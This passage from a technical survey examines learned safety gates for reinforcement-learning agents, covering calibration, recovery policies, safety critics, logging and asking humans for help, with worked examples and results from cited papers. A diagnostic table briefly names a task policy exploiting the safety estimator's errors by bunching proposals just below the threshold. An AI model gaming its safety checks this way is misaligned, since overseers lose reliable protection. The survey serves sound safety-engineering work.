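A designer can account for this by calibrating on the agent's picks. In each calibration case, the agent picks from ten candidates as it would in use, and the designer records the score and outcome of its pick. This works only while the agent keeps picking in the same way. A policy that learns from reward searches in a similar way over many updates, because it can earn reward from a risky action only if the gate wrongly allows it.

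### Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from the observation that the agent itself causes the shift. It doesn't know how the world will respond to a new policy, but it can calculate how often that policy would choose each action. It can therefore reweight the outcomes recorded under an older, safe policy. For a single update, with harm recorded as 0 or 1, the method has five steps:

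1. Run a safe policy π₀, whose risk is at most α, and record its actions and any violations.
2. Train a new policy π in any way, using separate data.
3. Cap the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's probability, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π(a | x), β π₀(a | x))

4. Give each recorded action the weight w = π_β / π₀. With l = 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, check that

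(Σ wᵢlᵢ + w_max) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max) ≤ α

5. Raise β in small steps from its lowest value, and keep the last value before the first failure.

The term w_max is the largest possible weight. Like the added 1 in conformal risk control, it treats the next action as a violation.

Suppose a gentle push loses the puck 0.1 percent of the time, a medium push 1 percent and a hard push 20 percent. The table shows how the cap changes the agent's behaviour.

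| Policy | Gentle pushes | Medium pushes | Hard pushes | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.4% |
| β = 0.2 | 83% | 15% | 2% | 0.6% |
| β = 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 1.5% |
| β = 5 | 22% | 67% | 11% | 2.9% |
| New policy, no cap | 10% | 30% | 60% | 12.3% |

With 999 recorded pushes and a limit of 2.5 percent, β = 1 would pass if the recorded violations matched the true risks. The largest weight is 5, and the check gives (15 + 5) / 1,004, or about 2 percent. With β = 5, the largest weight is about 11 and the check gives about 4 percent, which is over the limit. The agent can apply the cap by sampling from the new policy and accepting each action with probability min(1, βπ₀/π). At β = 1, it would accept only 1.7 percent of the hard pushes that the new policy proposes. This gate is randomised and uses the two policies' probabilities instead of a risk score.

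The order of the search matters because of the selection effect. If the agent simply chose the highest β whose estimated risk looked acceptable, it would favour underestimates. Prinster and colleagues therefore require every lower β to pass as well. Even so, their theorem gives a limit slightly above α:

expected harm ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) × s

Here s is the average relative change in β when one record changes. If s is 1 percent, a limit of 2.5 percent becomes nearly 3.5 percent. The steps in the table are far too coarse for a useful guarantee, because one extra violation could move β from 5 to 1. The theorem also assumes exact weights. These take too long to compute over several rounds of updates, so the experiments used approximations.

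In the hardest experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that resembles biomolecular design, and an infeasible sequence counted as a violation. Without a limit on violations, more than 80 percent of the proposals were soon infeasible. The method could hold the rate near a chosen limit while the sequences still improved. Limits above 60 percent gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations. In a second experiment, an agent chose which data to learn from. The method kept violations at the 20 percent limit on three datasets, and in some cases the agent's predictions were more accurate than without a limit.

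A third experiment tested a related rule that sets an ordinary threshold but doesn't require harm to fall as the threshold gets stricter. The rule was used to remove doubtful claims from a language model's medical answers. The share of false claims among those kept stayed at or below the target, and the rule kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, including *Learn then Test*. This is encouraging for gates, because this share is analogous to harm among executed actions.

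Limits of 20 or 60 percent are much looser than a gate on irreversible actions could use, and an infeasible sequence only wastes an evaluation. The method also assumes that the mix of situations stays the same. A robot's pushes determine where the puck will be for its next push, and reweighting the choice of action doesn't correct for that. A whole run could be treated as a single action, but then the ratios between the two policies would multiply. If each of 50 pushes were 1.2 times as likely under the new policy, the run would have a weight of about 9,100, and a few runs would determine the estimate.

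As with Bellman calibration, reweighting can't supply missing outcomes, so the safe policy must have some chance of taking every action the new policy might take.

### A guarantee for each chosen action

A limit on average risk can allow a dangerous kind of action. If 950 gentle pushes each have a risk of 0.2 percent and 50 hard pushes each have a risk of 10 percent, the average risk is about 0.7 percent, so a 1 percent limit would allow all of them. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds separately for each action the agent chooses.

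The agent works with a *prediction set*, the outcomes it can't rule out. It chooses the action whose worst case within that set is least bad. In the puck example, the agent pushes if the set contains only "stays". If the set also contains "falls", the worst case for pushing is −50, compared with −0.2 for deferring, so the agent defers.

Among the cases where the agent chooses a given action, the true outcome is guaranteed to lie outside the set at most a share α of the time. When the agent pushes, the only outcome that can lie outside the set is a fall, so at most a share α of executed pushes end in a fall. This limit holds on average, not with a chosen confidence level.

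The difficulty is circular. The set determines which action the agent chooses, and the choice determines which cases the guarantee has to cover. Zhu and colleagues handle this by calibrating everything together:

1. Give each action its own threshold, with a higher threshold producing a larger set.
2. For each calibration case, find the lowest threshold at which the set for the chosen action would contain the true outcome.
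3. For a new case, take each possible outcome in turn and add the case to the calibration data as if that outcome were true.
4. Refit all the thresholds, using a loss that penalises a threshold that is too low more than one that is too high. This puts each threshold at about the 1 − α quantile for its action.
5. Keep the outcome in the set if the refitted thresholds include it, then choose the action with the best worst case.

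They tested the method on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four actions, at an α of 5 percent. It was the only method that met the target for every action, and it made fewer critical errors, such as choosing a high-risk action for a vulnerable patient. An earlier method with only an average guarantee had a slightly better worst-case value but never chose quarantine, which the new method chose in 2.72 percent of cases. The new method's sets were still not very informative, since they contained 3.37 of the four diagnoses on average, compared with 3.25 for the earlier method. In a second test, on whether to recommend a film, the new method again met the target for both actions and reduced critical errors.

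Rare actions may get more caution than they need. With independent data and continuous scores, Zhu and colleagues prove that the coverage for an action exceeds its target by at most

(number of actions) / ((n + 1) × probability of choosing the action)

With four actions, 999 calibration cases and an action chosen 2.72 percent of the time, the bound is almost 15 percentage points. For an α of 5 percent, a bound this large is uninformative because it would allow a set that always contains the true outcome.

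The method needs a finite list of actions, so a designer would have to group a robot's continuous pushes into types. The guarantee would then hold for hard pushes as a group, but the risk could still be higher for hard pushes on a waxed table. The method also assumes exchangeable cases, so it doesn't handle a changing policy. Conformal Policy Control addresses that problem but gives only an average guarantee over actions.

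### Certifying a whole policy

An operator can also ask whether a trained policy is safe enough to use at all. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict from stress tests whether a policy's failure rate exceeds 5 percent, then adds a margin calculated from 500 other policies with known results. The operator deploys the policy if the prediction plus the margin is at most 0.05, and rejects it if the prediction alone is above 0.05. Otherwise the system abstains and a conventional controller takes over.

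In simulations of papermaking and a chemical plant, 4.4 percent of the deployed policies were unsafe, compared with 8.6 percent for the best alternative. The method reached a definite decision on 88.6 percent of policies. But its theorem limits the probability that a policy is both deployed and unsafe, here to 10 percent, so if the operator deploys half of the tested policies, up to 20 percent of the deployed ones could be unsafe.

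Jang and colleagues assume that the new policy is exchangeable with the 500 calibration policies, and they list biased selection of policies as a violation of this assumption. An operator who trains many policies and submits only the one with the best stress-test results would therefore lose the guarantee, unless they selected the calibration policies in the same way.

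## Running the gate inside a learning agent

Inside a learning agent, a gate also determines which actions produce any data to learn from. One time step runs as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action a in state s.
2. The estimator scores the pair (s, a) for risk and, in some designs, for uncertainty.
3. If the scores pass their thresholds, the agent executes a. Otherwise the fallback supplies a different action.
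4. The agent records the action, the next state, the reward and any violation.
5. Training updates the task policy and, in many designs, the estimator and the fallback.

Recording and updating cause most of the trouble, because the action the agent proposed may not be the one it carried out.

### An early design: Leave no Trace

In Eysenbach and colleagues' method, the reset policy provides the gate's score and takes over when the gate stops the agent, so it also gets practice from every stop. If the reset policy keeps failing, a person has to reset the scene.

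They first tried this in a small gridworld with cells that the agent could enter but not leave. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 percent, with little or no increase in the steps needed to solve the task. On the simulated pusher, where Q runs from 0 to 100, a threshold of 80 gave nearly the same reward as lower thresholds with 33 percent fewer manual resets. Only the threshold differs in these comparisons, so they are better evidence for the gate than the comparison with ordinary training, which needed twice as many resets on the pusher but also had no reset policy. (The pusher figures are medians over the runs that solved the task, which flatters any setting that sometimes fails.)

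With an ensemble of Q-functions, the designer has to choose how to combine the scores. Suppose five copies score a push at 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the threshold is 0.4. A pessimistic rule uses the lowest score and stops the push. A rule based on the mean, 0.47, allows it, and so does an optimistic rule, which stops a push only if every copy scores it below the threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* uses a compromise that averages only the worst scores.

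In the gridworld, only the optimistic rule explored efficiently. With the other two, the agent failed to solve the task at higher thresholds. In the continuous tasks, the choice of rule made little difference to resets or reward, but having an ensemble mattered. With a single network, the pusher agent failed to learn the task and still needed many manual resets. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that the ensemble helps mainly by making the scores less biased in new states, whichever rule the gate applies.

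They acknowledge, however, that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. The gate therefore can't protect the first few pucks.

### What to store after a stop

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan and colleagues reduce these early violations by training the safety critic and the recovery policy on recorded violations before the agent starts. The agent then executes a proposed action if its predicted risk is at most a threshold ε, and otherwise executes an action from the recovery policy. In their block-extraction task, removing this pretraining hurt performance badly, but freezing both networks after pretraining hurt it much less. A thousand recorded steps were enough for pretraining, although the main experiments used 20,000.

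Every stopped action leaves a record with two candidate actions in it, and Thananjeyan and colleagues store a different one for each learner.

| Learner | Action to store | What happens with the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy | The proposed action | The policy never connects its proposal with the interruption, so it keeps making the same proposal |
| Safety critic and recovery policy | The executed action | The critic credits the proposed action with the fallback's good outcome |

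The task policy rarely completed the task when its records left out the proposed action. The opposite mistake, recording the proposed action for the critic when the fallback was executed, is worse for safety. Suppose hard pushes lose the puck 20 percent of the time, and the fallback that replaces them loses it 0.5 percent of the time. If the critic's records pair hard pushes with the fallback's outcomes, its estimated risk for hard pushes falls towards 0.5 percent, and the gate starts allowing them.

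#### Agents that learn only from their own actions

Storing the proposed action suits algorithms that can learn from any policy's data. Others, such as PPO, are *on-policy*, meaning they assume that the current policy chose every action in the batch. Mixing in a recovery policy's actions breaks this assumption and biases each update to the task policy.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, remove the bias by leaving the recovery steps out of the sum that forms the gradient:

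∇J = E[(Σ mₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)) × return]

Here mₜ is 1 if the task policy acted at step t and 0 if the recovery policy did. The return still includes rewards from the recovery steps, so the task policy learns what its choices led to. The standard alternative is to reweight the recovery steps by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities, but this fails when the recovery policy is deterministic, because it has no probability density to divide by.

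They tested the method on three simulated walking robots, each with a ready-made recovery controller. Falls during training were 21 to 255 times rarer than with plain PPO. On the four-legged Ant, where 8.7 percent of recovery attempts still ended in a fall, the agent reached the target performance in all ten runs, compared with two for a version without the mask.

Their proof covers interventions that depend on the state alone, such as "the robot is leaning too far". It doesn't cover a gate that scores each proposed push, because the policy's own choice then affects whether the gate intervenes. One option is to treat the gate as part of the environment, so that the arm backing away is the result of proposing a hard push. But Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that many different unsafe proposals then lead to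 the same fallback action and result, so the critic that guides the task policy can't learn which of them was closest to acceptable.

Their own remedy is to blend the two actions instead of switching between them:

executed action = (1 − λ) × proposed action + λ × safe action

The weight λ rises smoothly with the estimated risk. At λ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the executed action also falls to half its usual value, so the agent explores less as danger grows. This gives smoother learning in tasks like balancing a pole, but it seems a poor fit for many irreversible actions. A shopping agent can't place half an order, and averaging a safe move to the left with a safe move to the right can send an agent into an obstacle straight ahead.

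### When the task policy and the fallback disagree

Suppose the mark lies beyond a risky strip of table. The task policy pushes the puck towards the strip, the gate stops it, and the recovery policy pulls the puck back. Then the task policy tries again. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) reports this behaviour in a simulated robot that had to drive around obstacles. The robot moved back and forth at the border of the risky zone, sometimes even after training had converged. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) calls this "chattering".

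Wang and colleagues added a reward for proposals that point the same way as the recovery action, but only where the predicted risk is high. They then switched the gate off and tested the task policies alone:

| How the task policy learned | Reward | Cost of violations |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| Gate | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| Gate and extra reward | 22.2 | 4.3 |

The extra reward nearly halved the cost but slightly reduced task reward. Training with the extra reward alone, without the gate, was not enough because the agent then had to learn caution by having accidents.

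Other designs subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the gate intervenes. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) lists a constant penalty and one proportional to the size of the correction. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) objects that the size of a correction may not reflect the danger, since a one-centimetre correction matters at the edge of a table but hardly at all in the middle. Its method instead constrains "imaginary" violations, the ones that would have happened without the filter. With a learned gate, those violations must be predicted, so any prediction error also affects the task policy.

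Whether the task policy needs such lessons depends on how good the gate is. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a policy trained and deployed with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. But unlike a learned gate, the filter in that result never lets the agent leave the safe set. If a gate catches 95 percent of harmful proposals, a policy that makes 100 such proposals causes 5 accidents on average, while a policy that makes 10 causes 0.5. Training the policy to propose fewer harmful actions is therefore worth some effort even if the gate stays on permanently.

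### Adding a threshold on uncertainty

A gate on predicted risk alone trusts the critic everywhere. Shithil and Liu added a separate limit on epistemic uncertainty. Their gate executes a proposed action only if

predicted risk < τ_risk and epistemic variance < τ_epi

An evidential critic estimates both risk and uncertainty in a single pass. The robot runs two such critics and uses the higher of the two values for each estimate. The critics and the fallback learn from recorded failures and recoveries before the agent starts. The fallback learns to imitate people steering the robot out of near-failures (200 examples for the hardware task) while keeping predicted risk low.

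They set the thresholds once, using 50 successful and 50 failed validation runs, and then kept them fixed.

| Task | τ_risk | τ_epi | Change in success when both thresholds move by 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a block from a stack (simulated) | 0.44 | 0.56 | Less than 8% |
| Carrying a nut to a peg (simulated) | 0.61 | 0.64 | Less than 9% |
| Plugging in a USB connector (real robot) | 0.65 | 0.45 | Less than 5% |

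These risk thresholds are far above the 2.4 percent from the puck example, so they would make little sense where one loss outweighs fifty successes. A hundred runs are also too few to support a strict limit, because even if a gate caught all 50 failures, its true miss rate could still be about 6 percent.

The uncertainty threshold, τ_epi, also works differently from a margin on the risk. The critic measures its variance on the log-odds scale, where a risk of 5 percent is −2.94. An action with that risk and a variance of 0.45 could be two standard deviations riskier than predicted and still have a risk of only 17 percent, well below 0.65, but the gate stops it anyway. The threshold therefore flags unfamiliar actions whatever their predicted risk, which is a reasonable use for a score whose units the data don't determine.

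#### The tests

In the hardware task, the robot had to pick up a USB connector and plug it in without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of a motherboard. Each method had three training sessions of three hours. The table gives unsafe events per training run and the final policy's success rate on the USB task.

| Method | Block: unsafe events | Nut: unsafe events | USB: unsafe events | USB: success |
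|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 270 | 450 | 56 | 0.71 |
| Gate on risk, point-estimate critic | 220 | 358 | 35 | 0.68 |
| Gate on risk, evidential critic | 234 | 360 | 32 | 0.66 |
| Gate on risk and uncertainty | 154 | 310 | 15 | 0.83 |

The gated agents all used the same recovery policy, so the differences between them come from the critic and the gating rule. When the gate used only predicted risk, the evidential critic was no better than the point-estimate critic. On the USB task, the difference between 35 and 32 is within the variation between sessions, and on the block task the evidential critic did slightly worse. Nearly all the improvement came from the uncertainty threshold, but uncertainty alone made a worse gate than risk alone. Across the three tasks, the combined gate had 31 percent fewer unsafe events than the gate using only uncertainty and 24 percent fewer than the gate using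 only risk.

There were only three sessions, but the fall from 35 to 15 is large relative to the standard deviations of 3 and 4. The larger concern is that a second threshold can only make a gate stricter, so a gate on risk alone with a lower threshold might have prevented some of the same events. The higher success rate suggests that the extra stops were well chosen, but the cleanest test would compare the two gates at equal execution rates.

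Fifteen unsafe events in three hours is one every twelve minutes, and Shithil and Liu state that the method does not formally guarantee zero violations. The critic detected 82 percent of unsafe USB runs in familiar conditions, but only 57 percent with extra objects on the table or different cable layouts. On the nut task, it detected 48 percent under changed conditions.

#### Good ranking with poor calibration

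Shithil and Liu also compared uncertainty estimates from their critic with those from an ensemble and from dropout sampling. One measure was the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On familiar USB data the results were:

| Method | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout sampling | 0.68 | 0.29 |
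| Ensemble | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Evidential critic | 0.92 | 0.07 |

The ensemble ranked cases much better than dropout did but had the worst calibration of the three methods, with its predicted probabilities differing from observed frequencies by 38 percentage points on average. Temperature scaling or a similar map could reduce that error without changing the ensemble's AUROC of 0.88. The evidential critic's AUROC was 0.92, and this difference is a fairer measure of its advantage over the ensemble than the difference in calibration.

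Both methods were easily fast enough for the real robot, which chose an action ten times a second and so had 100 milliseconds for each one. The evidential critic took 2.6 milliseconds and the ensemble 8.2, so speed, the other argument for the evidential critic, made little difference on this robot.

### Gates that stop too much

It is easy to make a critic more cautious. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains one to overestimate risk, to avoid missing dangers. It adds a term that raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already on record. As a side effect, the critic predicts the highest risk for novel actions, which a learning agent needs to try.

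A critic can lower an agent's performance even when it isn't made deliberately pessimistic. When Srinivasan and colleagues moved their agent to a harder version of a task in which a robot hand rotates a cube, it had fewer failures than an unrestricted agent but also performed worse.

A higher threshold can offset pessimism that only changes the scale of the risk scores. It can't fix scores that pessimism has flattened, so that pushes with true risks of 1, 5 and 20 percent all score about 60 percent.

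Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, concentrate the pessimism where the critic is uncertain. For each recorded action they compute u, which measures how strongly that example could still change the critic's parameters. The weight on the conservative term is then

log(1 + u) × 2 if the predicted cost is above the batch average

log(1 + u) × 1 otherwise

Familiar actions have a small u, so their predictions stay close to the ordinary ones. After each update, the method also picks the most uncertain actions and trains the critic on costs interpolated for them from similar actions with confident predictions.

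The table gives average reward and cost per episode. Higher reward and lower cost are better.

| Task | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-weighted critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
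| HalfCheetah | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Bethell and colleagues report about 40 percent fewer violations than an agent with no safety critic, whose cost on CarButton1 was 9.50. Compared with the ordinary critic, their method barely changed the cost on that task and raised the reward by a quarter. On CarButton2 it tripled the reward but also raised the cost by more than half. On FetchReach, where the conservative critic did badly on both reward and cost, the new method recovered the reward at about the ordinary critic's cost. The method therefore mostly recovers reward lost with other critics, and only sometimes makes the agent safer.

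The critic also shapes the policy during training, through a penalty whose weight adjusts to the observed cost, and isn't a gate that stops actions at execution. Its largest advantage was in the slope of its predictions, where its error was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative one. This helps a policy that learns from the slope, but a gate only compares a score with a threshold. The contrast between safe and unsafe regions matters more for a gate, and there the conservative critic had the lowest error, 0.04 compared with 0.08.

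The interpolated costs also need caution, because they are guesses about actions whose outcomes nobody has seen. If every recorded push near the edge left the object on the table, interpolation will label a slightly harder push as safe too. Interpolation does help in Bethell and colleagues' benchmarks, where removing it raised the cost on all six tasks.

### Blocked actions never get a label

Experience corrects a gate's missed dangers but not its false alarms. If the gate underestimates the risk of a push, the agent loses pucks and the estimate soon rises. But when an overestimate makes the gate block a push, the agent sees no outcome that could lower the estimate.

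*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) studies the same problem in lending, where a bank sees repayments only on loans it approved. A model that wrongly rejects some group collects too little data on that group and, even with continual feedback, "never ends up correcting itself".

One unlucky result can permanently close the gate on a worthwhile action. Suppose Bernanke's urn starts with 1 black marble and 49 white ones, for an estimated risk of 2 percent, and the true risk is 1 percent. Both are below the 2.4 percent threshold, so the gate correctly starts open. But if the agent loses a puck in any of its first 33 pushes, which has a 28 percent chance of happening, the estimate rises above the threshold and the agent stops pushing. Without further pushes, it adds no white marbles to the urn, so the estimate never comes back down.

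This probably explains why the optimistic rule was the only one to explore well in the gridworld. The critics there store a separate value for every cell and action, so they learn nothing about an action that is stopped. Under the optimistic rule, the agent keeps trying an action as long as any copy scores it as acceptable, and these attempts supply the missing labels. In the continuous tasks, a network's score for a stopped push can change when the agent makes similar pushes nearby. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest such generalisation as one reason the choice of rule mattered less there.

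The reset policy also helps, because each stop makes it practise from a state near the gate's boundary. As its success rate there improves, the boundary moves outwards. In a task where the reset policy had to put a peg back into its hole, the stops occurred further and further from the hole as training went on. A fallback that only freezes the arm would not provide this practice.

*MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) deliberately starts with a pessimistic critic, trained mostly on violations from similar environments, that becomes less pessimistic as it learns from the task policy's own steps. In simulation, this cut violations in unfamiliar environments by up to half. The method relies on the executed steps being similar enough to the stopped ones. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* describes a filter that adjusts its switching rule based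 on its prediction errors, but it can't measure how a replaced action would have turned out.

The direct remedy is to execute a small random share of the actions the gate would stop, and to record that share so that an audit can reweight the outcomes. This is slow and can be expensive. If the agent releases 1 in 100 of the pushes with a predicted risk of 5 percent, it takes 12,400 proposals to collect the 124 pushes without a loss that would justify opening the gate. If the 5 percent estimate is right, 124 releases would lose about six pucks unless someone ended the trial early. That loss is tolerable for pucks, but where a single loss is unacceptable, the labels have to come from a simulator, from cheap stand-ins for the real object, or from a person who can judge the action without carrying it out.

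### What to log

Accident counts alone can't distinguish a better agent from a stricter gate, so the log for each time step should hold:

- the state, the proposed action and the executed action
- every ensemble member's score, the thresholds in force, and which one stopped the action
- the outcome, and whether the task policy or the fallback was in control
- the versions of the policy and the estimator
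- the probability of release, if the agent randomly executes some stopped actions

With these records, different failures leave different traces.

| Failure | Sign in the log | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| The estimator misses dangers | Accidents follow actions that passed with low scores | Calibration just below the threshold |
| The fallback is too weak | Accidents happen while the fallback is in control | The fallback's success rate from each kind of state |
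| The gate is over-cautious | The execution rate is low or falling, and released actions do no harm | Scores just above the threshold |
| The critic's records hold the wrong action | Scores for stopped actions fall, though the agent has executed none like them | Which action the critic's data contain |
| The two policies are in a standoff | Control switches back and forth while the state barely changes | Whether the proposals and fallback actions point in opposite directions |
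| The task policy exploits the estimator's errors | Proposals bunch just below the threshold, with more harm there than predicted | Calibration on recent proposals only |
| The critic forgets old accidents | Scores fall on a fixed set of recorded violations | The share of violations in its training batches |

It matters most to distinguish a missed danger from a weak fallback, because they need different repairs. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when the violation happened. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to avoid it. A stricter threshold would help in such cases only by giving the fallback more time. In the block-extraction task, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model of the robot's surroundings did much better than one without such a model, although both used the same kind of critic.

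The intervention rate can understate how unsafe the task policy is. Daneshmand and colleagues distinguish the share of steps on which the recovery policy acts from the share of time the task policy would spend outside the safe region on its own. Counting interventions gives the first number, but only a run with the gate off can measure the second, because each intervention returns the agent to safety before it can drift further. A robot with interventions on 2 percent of its steps might spend most of its time in danger without the gate. For irreversible actions, the run with the gate off should take place in a simulator.

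## Asking for help instead of acting

A person can help in ways a recovery policy hasn't learned, such as noticing that the table is waxed or picking up the puck. But people's time is expensive, so Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, subtract a penalty from the reward for each step under an expert's control. The penalty is a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step, so at α = 1 an agent that always hands over control earns about zero reward.

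The value of asking for help depends on how much better the human operator would do than the agent. Suppose a push has a 5 percent risk of losing the puck, which gives it an expected value of 1 − 51 × 0.05 = −1.55, and each request subtracts 0.2. If the operator could make the push with a risk of only 1 percent, asking has an expected value of 0.49 − 0.2 = 0.29. If the risk comes from vibrations that would disturb the operator's push just as much, asking and then pushing has an expected value of −1.55 − 0.2 = −1.75.

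### Asking when the return varies

Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, proposed HULA, an agent that asks for help when the variance of its return is high. A Q-function gives only the mean return. HULA trains a second estimator, M, for the second moment, which is the average of the squared return. The return from one step is r + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next step, and squaring this gives

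M(s, a) = r² + 2γr E[Q(s′, a′)] + γ² E[M(s′, a′)]

The variance is M − Q². The formula printed in the paper leaves out the factor r in the middle term. The agent updates M from recorded steps, just as it updates Q, so it needs no expert during training. Once deployed, it asks for help whenever the variance reaches a threshold.

Singi and colleagues tested HULA on three small grid maps. On two of them, the agent moved as intended with probability 0.45 and otherwise in a random direction. On the third, it saw only the cells around it, and several places looked identical. They compared HULA with agents that learned when to ask by calling the expert during training, with a penalty for each call.

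| Map | Share of the 10 highest-variance states that HULA identified | Return compared with agents trained with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Traps | 80% | Similar for the same number of calls |
| Shortcut | 60% | Lower |
| Ambiguous position | 70% | Higher with few calls, similar with many |

On the first two maps, each of the other agents asked the expert for help about 70,000 times during training. They did better than HULA on the shortcut map because they learned to head for the risky shortcut and ask for help there. HULA learns its route as if help were unavailable, so it took the longer way.

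#### Harmless randomness

The variance of the return can also be high when nothing bad can happen. If a push earns 1 or loses 50, a 2.4 percent risk of the loss gives a variance of about 61. An agent that asks for help when the variance exceeds 60 would ask about this push, but it would also ask about a harmless action that earns 0 or 20 with equal chances, which has a variance of 100. When an action has only two possible outcomes, the variance is low if either one is nearly certain, so the agent wouldn't ask about a push that is almost sure to lose 50.

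This problem isn't visible on the grid maps. On the two slippery maps, the expert's moves never slipped, so asking for help removed the randomness, which a human operator usually can't do. If the expert's moves had slipped too, asking would have gained little, since an agent can learn the best moves on these maps by itself.

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel et al., 2026) defends asking for help when the uncertainty comes from chance. A car at a junction with a blocked view can't learn from experience what is behind the corner this time, but it still has reason to be careful. The paper's agent asks for help if the members of its ensemble disagree or if the variance among the worst outcomes is high. Considering only the worst outcomes partly answers the objection to asking about chance. The action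 that earns 0 or 20 always earns 0 in the worst half of cases, so its variance there is zero and doesn't prompt a request. In simulation, advice raised the success rate by 5 to 7 percent. The argument still depends on the expert handling the junction better than the agent does.

In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) directly estimate the value of the information an agent would gain by asking for help. Their agent predicts the possible replies, works out what it would do after each, and asks only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds the penalty for asking. It therefore doesn't ask in an unfamiliar state if every plausible reply would lead to the same action.

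The results are modest. In one simulated task with language models as advisers, the method earned slightly more than never asking for help. It made about 80 calls, compared with about 3,400 for constant asking, which did worse than never asking because the advice was often poor. In a second task, the method gained nothing but still made about 60 calls. Shihab and colleagues also compared the method with agents that made the same number of calls at other times. The method beat random timing in only one of four comparisons and never beat using up the calls early.

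Asking for help at random times is a strong baseline elsewhere too. Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, and no method came first in more than three. In several environments, asking at random with a tuned probability beat more elaborate methods. A new method for deciding when to ask should therefore have to beat random requests made at the same rate.

All these experts were programs, but *Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023) includes a test with a real person, who helped a robot navigate in a new setting. Success rose from below 10 percent to 92 percent, but the demand on the person was large, with a human interaction rate of 0.23.

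### Asking after the puck has fallen

The agent in *When to Ask for Help* asks for a reset when it believes it is stuck. It works in a cycle:

1. A classifier estimates whether the agent can still get back from its current state.
2. If the estimate falls below 0.5, the agent requests a reset. It can make some random moves while it waits, to collect more examples of stuck states.
3. The person finds the first irreversible state by binary search, which labels every state since the last reset.
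4. The classifier trains on all the labels so far, and the person resets the scene.

The labels also teach the agent to avoid getting stuck. When an action leads to an irreversible state, training sets its Q-value to

(R_min − ε) / (1 − γ)

This is the value of receiving a reward slightly below the task's minimum at every step forever. With R_min = 0, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it is −10.

| Simulated task | Labels | Resets |
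|---|---|---|
| Maze with trenches | 3,260 | Fixed schedule |
| Moving a mug on a table | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | 2,083 | 124 |
| Running at a set speed | 8,748 | About 750 |

Methods that need a label at every step would have used 200,000 labels in the maze and 3 million in the running task. In the mug and peg tasks, the agent asked for a reset about once every 25,000 steps and used 13 to 17 labels each time, about as many as a binary search through 25,000 states requires. It needed far fewer resets than *Leave no Trace*. In the running task, it needed about as many resets as a method that received the true label at every step.

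This saves the person from watching the robot, but the request comes after the puck has fallen. To prevent the fall, a gate would have to apply the classifier to the predicted next state, and a cut-off of 0.5 would be far too lax at a risk limit of 2.4 percent. The classifier's errors would also matter more in a gate. In the maze, it labelled almost everything off the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left. This helped keep the agent on its route, but a gate would block any later task that needed those places. The classifier is likely to make the opposite error when irreversible states first appear late in training. It may then mistake a stuck state for a reversible one, so the robot stays stuck without asking for help.

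### A model of catastrophe and a mentor

None of these methods guarantees that the agent will ask before a disaster. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when such a guarantee is possible. In each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action that the mentor's own fixed policy would take. The payoff μ is the probability of getting through the round without catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving all the rounds is therefore the product of the payoffs, and the agent's regret is

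regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

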